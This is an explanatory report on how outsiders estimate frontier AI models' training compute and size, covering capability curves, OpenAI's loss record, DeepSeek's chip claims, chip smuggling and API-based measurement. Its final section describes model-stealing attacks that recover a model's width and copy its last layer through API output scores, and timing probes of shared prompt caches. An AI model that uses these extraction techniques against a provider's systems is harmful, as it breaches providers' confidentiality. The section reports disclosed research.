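| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
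| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Epoch is confident in its estimate of the model's training compute, so the model makes a good test case. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have nearly the same score as gpt-oss-120b. An outsider who assumed that gpt-oss-120b used as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 would have estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 18 percent below Epoch's figure. Assuming that it used as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost seven times Epoch's figure.

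For GPT-5, the choice of comparison model matters even more. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 both score slightly lower than GPT-5, but GPT-5 might have needed a little over 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP judging by Kimi K2.5, or more than 5 × 10²⁶ judging by Grok 4. Fitting a curve to many models averages out some of this difference, but the estimate still depends on which models are included.

The method overestimates the compute of newer models because its curve was fitted to older models, which needed more compute to reach the same performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains in efficiency by training small models with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions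 of times less than GPT-5, so the factors could be quite different for frontier models.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Ivanov found the same pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models equally good at predicting text, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval: 4.8 to 9.0), about half the overall rate of improvement among the best open models.

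A distilled model can also score well after a fairly small training run. Its score partly reflects the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from, so the curve overestimates the distilled model's own training compute.

Because of these biases, Epoch could not have reached its conclusion about GPT-4.5 from scores alone. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference of about a year of progress at the frontier. A method that treats higher scores as a sign of more compute would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 in training compute.

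### What "training compute" leaves out

Which of the two models took more compute depends on what is counted. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total because OpenAI's research spending had nearly doubled. The total includes experiments and abandoned training runs. Denain and Wu's 9.6 percent figure suggests that this work is most of what OpenAI pays for, but outsiders can't divide it among particular models because many experiments inform several models at once.

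Synthetic data is harder to classify. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one. At 2 operations per parameter per token, writing the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3 percent of the GPT-5 estimate. Training the larger model may have taken more compute than the smaller model's whole training run, and it is unclear whether any of that compute should count towards the smaller model's total. Epoch raises this question but doesn't settle it. The question largely doesn't arise for MAI-Thinking-1, because Microsoft AI (2026) used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the data it collected.

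When a model is built directly on an earlier one, Epoch AI includes the earlier model's pretraining in the total and records later fine-tuning separately. The total therefore includes the compute used to train weights that the new model reuses, but normally excludes the compute used to train a model whose outputs it learns from, even though either can save a developer a great deal of training. Two companies could accurately report different totals for nearly the same work.

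### Leading models without an estimate

Most of the models that followed GPT-5 don't have even a speculative estimate of training compute. A version of Epoch AI's table that runs to May 2026 lists 20 GPT, Claude and Gemini models newer than GPT-5, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training compute figure for any of them. Most of the newer models that do have a figure are Chinese and have open weights, such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

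Epoch still tracks what the leading models can do. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capabilities index, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The following month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same publication. Anyone with access can test a model, but measuring its training requires information that the developer holds. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies know how much compute they used for each model and could publish it right away.

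### What OpenAI's loss record adds

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different measurement of its training, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

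Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the average over all tokens:

**loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)**

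According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper plots the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fits two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Outsiders could now see that something about pretraining had changed sharply during a period for which Epoch's table has no compute figures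 for OpenAI's leading models.

The record also provides a partial check on Epoch's argument about GPT-5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had a loss close to GPT-4's, and that OpenAI's models did not match GPT-4.5's loss again until GPT-5.5. We would expect this if OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4.5 on much more compute than the early GPT-5 models. It does not settle which used more compute in total, because the loss excludes reinforcement learning, which was already the weakest part of the argument.

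Outsiders also cannot convert the losses into FLOP. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI did not provide. Without it, a falling loss could mean more compute, better algorithms or better data. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the acceleration may have an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with much more compute. If so, the training compute of OpenAI's newest models may have jumped, as Epoch predicted for GPT-6. But the published losses are also consistent with much smaller growth in compute, with better methods producing most of the improvement.

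The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and that the small test set may have distorted the shape of the curve. The test set consists of code, and recent models train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress. This last problem looks minor, at least for open models, because Ivanov found that their losses on code and on web text were strongly correlated.

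Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But losses from companies that use different test data and tokens are not directly comparable.

Ivanov could calculate the losses of open models because anyone can download their weights. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published numbers because the test data come from its own codebase and they do not have its base models. A developer that wanted to appear less advanced might also be able to raise its model's loss artificially. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but can still be arbitrarily capable.

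## DeepSeek's hardware claims and the evidence of chip supply

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-5, the Chinese company DeepSeek published training figures for DeepSeek-V3, the model it released in December 2024, but many people did not believe them. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek reported pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, in about 2.66 million chip-hours. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export controls, calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the whole training run came to $5.6 million, which seemed far too little for a model that scored about as well as leading American ones.

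### Do the figures fit together?

DeepSeek gave the inputs to both standard formulas, so an outsider can check one against the other. The parameters and tokens give the operation count:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Spread over 2.66 million hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI gives the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers as 9.89 × 10¹⁴, so the implied utilisation is:

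**3.4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 35 percent**

This is within the typical range of 30 to 50 percent. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and 3.4 × 10¹⁴ is only 17 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak, so if anything the run looks slow for the hardware. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains why. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, and its experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another. Delivering the tokens to their experts over the slower of the cluster's two networks would have taken more than 11 days of the 55-day run, not counting the return trip or the adjustment of the parameters. DeepSeek reduced this delay by overlapping communication with calculation and by keeping much of the traffic on the faster network.

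Epoch itself put utilisation at 23 percent of the 8-bit peak because it assumed that DeepSeek had the slower of two versions of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, describes the faster version and reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the original figure. The paper puts utilisation at 39 to 44 percent of the 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts attention, which the simple formula mostly leaves out.

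All of these numbers except the parameter count come from DeepSeek alone. Epoch confirmed the largest part of that count from the published model files, multiplying out the dimensions of the experts to get about 654 billion parameters. The token count and GPU-hours can't be checked this way. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many GPU-hours as it reported, the implied utilisation would still be 35 percent and the figures would still be consistent. Comparing the compute with the GPU-hours can only rule out impossible claims, since 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes at least 460,000 GPU-hours on H800s even at their peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek reported nearly six times that minimum, so its claim is plausible but unproven.

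A comparison with Meta adds some support for DeepSeek's figure. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on a similar number of tokens, about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, so its operation count is also about 11 times as high. Meta and DeepSeek apparently got nearly the same amount of work out of each chip-hour, and the difference in chip-hours comes almost entirely from the number of active parameters.

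### What the $5.6 million covered

The $5.6 million figure is 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages of training, multiplied by a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's own statement that the costs exclude earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". Many people nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing a frontier model.

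The best-known rebuttal was *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. The two companies shared these chips for trading, research, training and serving users.

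These figures can both be right, because one is the rental value of a single training run and the other is the cost of everything the run depended on. Patel and colleagues describe the $6 million as the chip cost of pretraining. Their estimate is also consistent with the run DeepSeek described, which would have needed about a fifth of the H800s they think it had. If all 50,000 chips were as fast as an H800, they could have supplied 2.66 million chip-hours in a little over two days. Having that many chips would have let DeepSeek train on far more compute than it reported, but is not evidence that DeepSeek did so.

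Neither side published records that would settle the matter. DeepSeek released the model and a consistent set of figures, but no logs or invoices. Patel and colleagues relied on a commercial model of chip shipments and present their chip counts as beliefs. On the narrower question of the training run's cost, Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated it.

The same argument continued over DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. The R1 paper did not mention compute, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately because the figure would show that it had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI used the paper to estimate the cost, multiplying the number of training steps by the number of answers generated per step, the average length of an answer and the operations per token. The paper did not give the number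 of answers per step, so Epoch took it from DeepSeek's earlier work. Epoch estimated that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million.

DeepSeek later published its own figure in *Nature*. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, the run used 512 H800s. If DeepSeek's figure is accurate and covers the same work, Epoch's estimate was about 3.4 times too high. That is fairly good for a calculation that relied on a guess, and critics had suspected an error in the opposite direction. US officials had also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s it was not allowed to have. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before restrictions on them took effect. This is rare evidence from a company other than DeepSeek, but Nvidia could not tell from its sales records how DeepSeek had used the chips.

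### Counting chips from sales and customs records

Nvidia's confirmation is an example of supply evidence. A developer controls what it publishes about a training run, but manufacturers, server makers and customs agencies also keep records of its chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI describes using earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each manufacturer has sold. It then divides the chips among owners. For China, it mostly counts chips designed for that market, such as the H800 and its successor, the H20, along with Huawei's chips.

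Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists several gaps in this method. A manufacturer records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the chips may not come into use until weeks or months later. Smuggled chips do not appear in the data. Epoch also puts all Chinese owners into a single category, so its data cannot show how many chips DeepSeek has.

The number of chips can also be a misleading measure of computing capacity. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. But many of the Nvidia chips were H20s, which are much slower than H100s. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025, with the combined capacity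 of only 220,000 H100s. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that after those sales stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

Customs records provide a separate count of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with domestic production figures and reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own production. Customs data can also reveal hidden shipments, because two countries record the same goods. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The missing servers could plausibly appear in China's records because selling these chips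 is legal there. But customs figures can also differ without smuggling, for example when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they were sent from.

A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Smugglers could have been moving the servers on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get their orders in before a new US export rule took effect.

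### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It calculates the total through the end of 2025 in two ways and arrives at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate, from Epoch, starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, covering about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Almost 90 percent of this total comes from two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though they explicitly place only $510 million of those servers in China. In the second, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that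 none of the missing 50,000 went to China. It also has to guess what share of smuggling is exposed, and uses a range of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch's other estimate uses sales inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors that journalists found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which Epoch puts at about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median is 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 in the estimate based on diverted chips.

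Two earlier estimates are lower, though all the intervals overlap. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that urged the US government to gather better information on the scale of smuggling (CNAS, 2025). The other is by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives all three in H100e, using Epoch's conversion.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent interval |
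|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence of their accuracy, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would therefore affect all three. A September 2026 study by C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips that appeared explicitly in six months of public records. C4ADS says the result almost certainly understates the true volume but cannot say by how much.

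### What China can make itself

Outsiders can partly observe the limits on Chinese chip production. US and allied controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of the capacity Nvidia will ship. Only about 240,000 of the Huawei chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled supplies.

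Estimates of past production show how inaccurate such limits can be. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, collected forecasts for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire assumed 800,000, a deliberately high figure. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year, four times the Commerce Department's figure.

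Hidden imports of components probably account for part of the difference. McGuire reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the US restricted it in December 2024. An outsider who knew the capacity of every Chinese factory would still have underestimated how many finished chips Huawei could assemble. As the stockpile runs out in 2026, Chinese production should become a better guide to chip supply, unless smuggling replenishes it.

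### From a national total to one training run

Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million across Epoch's interval for smuggling. The amount of smuggling is uncertain by a factor of more than five, but the national total varies by less than a factor of two. The true uncertainty in the total is larger, because the 1.2 million is also an estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of known Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little about its clusters.

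If 1.9 million H100e ran for a year at 30 percent utilisation, they would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. As with a single data centre, this is only an upper limit. Nobody could have used 10²⁹ FLOP on chips in China in one year, even at the top of the range and with 50 percent utilisation. But DeepSeek-V3 would have used about one part in 11,000 of the country's annual capacity, so outsiders could not tell from the national total if DeepSeek had secretly used ten times as much compute as it reported.

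Chip supply limits any one company much more tightly than it limits China as a whole, but outsiders know much less about a single company's supply. Blablová and Rahman point out that China's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, but that dozens of developers share them and use many of them to serve customers. To work out one developer's share, outsiders need purchase records, leaks or an identified site such as Huawei's Horinger campus.

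The national limit also changes with trade policy. Under a January 2026 rule, the US began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so exports on that scale would increase China's end-of-2025 total by about half.

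### DeepSeek's Huawei chips and Meituan's 50,000

Chinese developers have an incentive to present their models as trained on Chinese chips, and outsiders have little direct evidence of which chips trained a model. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's hardware. Reuters later reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training, but it was unclear which part.

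In July, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated online. Liang reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving users, which depends heavily on memory. For training a frontier model, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips, so the allocation would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

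Cunningham concludes that 16,000 chips could handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training, but that the transcript does not show that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei hardware. The number of chips does not rule out that it did. If each chip had the peak speed of Huawei's newest chip, 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and ran at 30 percent utilisation, 16,000 of them could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in about eight days. It is less certain that they would keep working together for that long. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

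Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local services company, made a stronger claim in June 2026. It said that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham tested this in much the same way as others had tested DeepSeek's figures. LongCat uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan reported more than 35 trillion tokens:

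**6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Cunningham inferred the likely chip from Meituan's statement that its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip. The 910B has a 16-bit peak of 3.76 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30 percent utilisation, which Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, the run would need about 1.03 million chip-days of uninterrupted work. Cunningham assumes that failures and restarts leave only 40 to 75 percent of the time productive, so 50,000 chips would need between 28 and 52 days.

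This is a believable length for a training run, and Cunningham judges the claim technically feasible. But the check is weaker than the one on DeepSeek, because Meituan did not publish the run's duration or utilisation. With half as many chips, the same calculation gives two to three and a half months, which is also believable. So the calculation shows that 50,000 chips would have been enough, but not that Meituan used that many.

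Supply figures offer a check independent of Meituan's own statements. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, so 50,000 would be a quarter of one year's output. That is a lot for a delivery company to obtain, but not impossible, and other Chinese manufacturers also sell AI chips. Nvidia chips could still have done part of the work, and the finished weights do not record which chips were used.

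### Rented chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can use chips located outside China. McGuire explains that US export controls stop Chinese companies from owning the most advanced American chips but let them rent the same chips through the cloud. Epoch's estimate of smuggling excludes these rented chips, and its ownership data count them as the cloud company's. Customs records list them under the country where the servers are.

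*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent. That is nearly five times the estimated total for China, although most of it presumably goes to customers elsewhere. China's total therefore limits what companies can train inside the country, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can train overall.

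A developer can take its data to chips in another country. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report. If the report is accurate, only people, data and finished models needed to cross the Chinese border, and chip statistics do not record any of these.

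Renting also makes it harder to tell legal use from smuggling. Megaspeed rents out chips in Southeast Asia, but C4ADS found that it has a network of owners that may have ties to China. Its servers could count as ordinary foreign cloud capacity or as a Chinese company's hardware, depending on who controls Megaspeed.

Cloud companies know which account rented which chips and for how long, information missing from sales and customs data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing unless it requires providers to identify their customers. Even then, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be easy to overlook, because it would take only 2,048 chips for about 54 days, or roughly one in every 4,400 chips for rent.

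## What a model's outputs and response times reveal about its size

Chip records can at best identify the company that rented the hardware. The finished model is a separate source of evidence, because anyone who pays for access can study its replies. Developers sell this access through an API, which lets a customer's program send the model a prompt and receive its output. Some APIs have also returned the numerical scores behind the output, and customers can time the replies from any API. Researchers have tried to use the scores, the response times and the facts a model can recall to estimate its number of parameters, one of the two inputs to the operation count.

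### How output scores revealed a model's width

Before choosing the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, its internal vector. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary:

**scores = output matrix × internal vector**

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The 32,000 scores therefore cannot vary freely. In a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, every possible set of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. The scores of a full-size model likewise occupy as many dimensions as its width, so anyone who can observe enough full sets of scores can work out the width.

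Two teams published this finding at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested the method on six open models of known width. For five of them, the estimate differed from the true width by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary numerical precision the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. OpenAI then let them test five of its commercial models and confirmed all five widths. The researchers published the widths of ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), which OpenAI had retired, but withheld those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request. Copying the whole last layer of ada and babbage cost under $20, and finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200.

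In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. The work cost under $1,000, and OpenAI did not confirm the result. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions but concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. About 500 faulty outputs among the nearly 6,000 they collected would explain the gap. That is plausible, but the estimate is partly a guess based on what developers usually do.

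### From width to training compute

Width is only one of the numbers that determine a model's parameter count. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a formula for models built like Meta's Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, it comes to roughly:

**parameters ≈ 13 × layers × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width**

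A model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would have about 7.8 billion parameters if it had 32 layers and 14.8 billion if it had 64. Developers tend to increase depth and width together. LLaMA 65B is twice as wide as LLaMA 7B and has about nine times as many parameters.

A model's width reveals even less about its total size if the model is a mixture of experts, because a developer can add experts without changing the width. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token, as most known models of its width do, but warned that its total parameter count could be much higher.

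Outsiders could not calculate training compute from an exact parameter count alone, because API responses contain no record of how many tokens the developer trained on. According to the developers' figures, LongCat 2.0 uses 1.3 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 but took about three times as much compute to train, because Meituan also used more than twice as many tokens.

### What providers removed, and what it costs to do without

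OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now return a score only for the token the model produced, and no longer let customers adjust the scores, as both 2024 methods required. Finlayson and colleagues had argued against such changes. They thought knowing the width would not help a competitor much, and that the same scores would let customers notice if a provider quietly replaced a model.

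Ellis and colleagues then showed that some of the signal remained despite the restrictions. Their method estimated the width of 32 open models with an average error of 23 percent. By adding response times, they could also estimate the parameter counts of models with more than 3 billion parameters. The average error was about 53 percent when they knew the width and about 65 percent when they had to estimate it.

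The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 in June 2025. At that price, one estimate would cost around $800,000. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model, because none of the 32 models had more than 30 billion parameters.

A provider can also make the signal misleading instead of removing it. Carlini and colleagues describe padding the last layer so that a model appears wider than it is, with almost no effect on its output. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

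### Speed and price

A chip has to read all of a model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a larger model should be slower on the same hardware. *HARISSA* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen 3.5 models run on a single Nvidia A40 chip with one request at a time. The 2-billion-parameter version took 7.9 milliseconds per token, the 4-billion version 17.1 and the 9-billion version 30.5.

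Under these conditions, speed can be a good guide to size. Cogito v1, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, took 28.0 milliseconds per token. Scaling down from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model would give an estimate of 8.3 billion. The same calculation is much less accurate for the largest Qwen model, which has 27 billion parameters and took 49.6 milliseconds per token. It would give an estimate of fewer than 15 billion.

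A commercial service's response times depend on how it runs the model as well as on the model's size. Services process many users' requests together in batches, which makes each token cheaper but each user's reply slower. They can also speed up replies by spreading the model over more chips, at a higher cost. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off and compares it with real services. Excluding Groq, which uses its own chips, the fastest service for Llama 3 8B produced about 400 tokens per second at 20 cents per million tokens, and the fastest for Llama 3 70B produced about 150 at 90 cents. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters, but it was only 2.7 times slower and 4.5 times more expensive.

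Customers usually don't know the batch size or the type of chip. Response time also includes any time a request spends waiting, as *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) points out. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times at the hosting company Together AI varied less on chips reserved for one customer than on shared ones.

Speculative decoding can also make a model seem smaller than it is. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. If each pass yields three tokens on average instead of one, the large model can seem up to three times as fast, and an outsider who doesn't know about the draft model might think it a third of its real size. The speedup depends on how predictable the text is, so the same model could seem to be different sizes on different prompts.

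With sparse models (mixtures of experts), it isn't even clear which parameter count the price should reflect. These are the prices that one hosting company, Fireworks, charged for output in June 2025, as listed in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | $0.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | $0.88 |
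| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | $8.00 |

The two cheaper models cost almost the same, although one has more than three times as many parameters in total and the other uses more than three times as many per token. DeepSeek-R1 cost over twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B while using less than a tenth as many parameters per token. Prices also include whatever profit margin the provider chooses.

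Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of size estimates based on speed and price at a factor of two or more. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the leading models of late 2024 were about ten times smaller than GPT-4, which the article puts at 1.8 trillion parameters. The conclusion that they were much smaller could hold even if either size were off by a factor of two, but OpenAI has never confirmed the figure for GPT-4.

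### A timing test that compares a service with itself

Timing works much better for narrower questions, such as whether a provider uses prompt caching. With prompt caching, a provider stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same text, which saves work and makes the second reply faster. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by comparing reply times for new prompts with reply times for prompts that a cache should speed up.

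Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared at least one model's cache among all customers, so a customer who got a fast reply could in principle infer that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The researchers tried to reconstruct other people's prompts this way but could not do it in practice.

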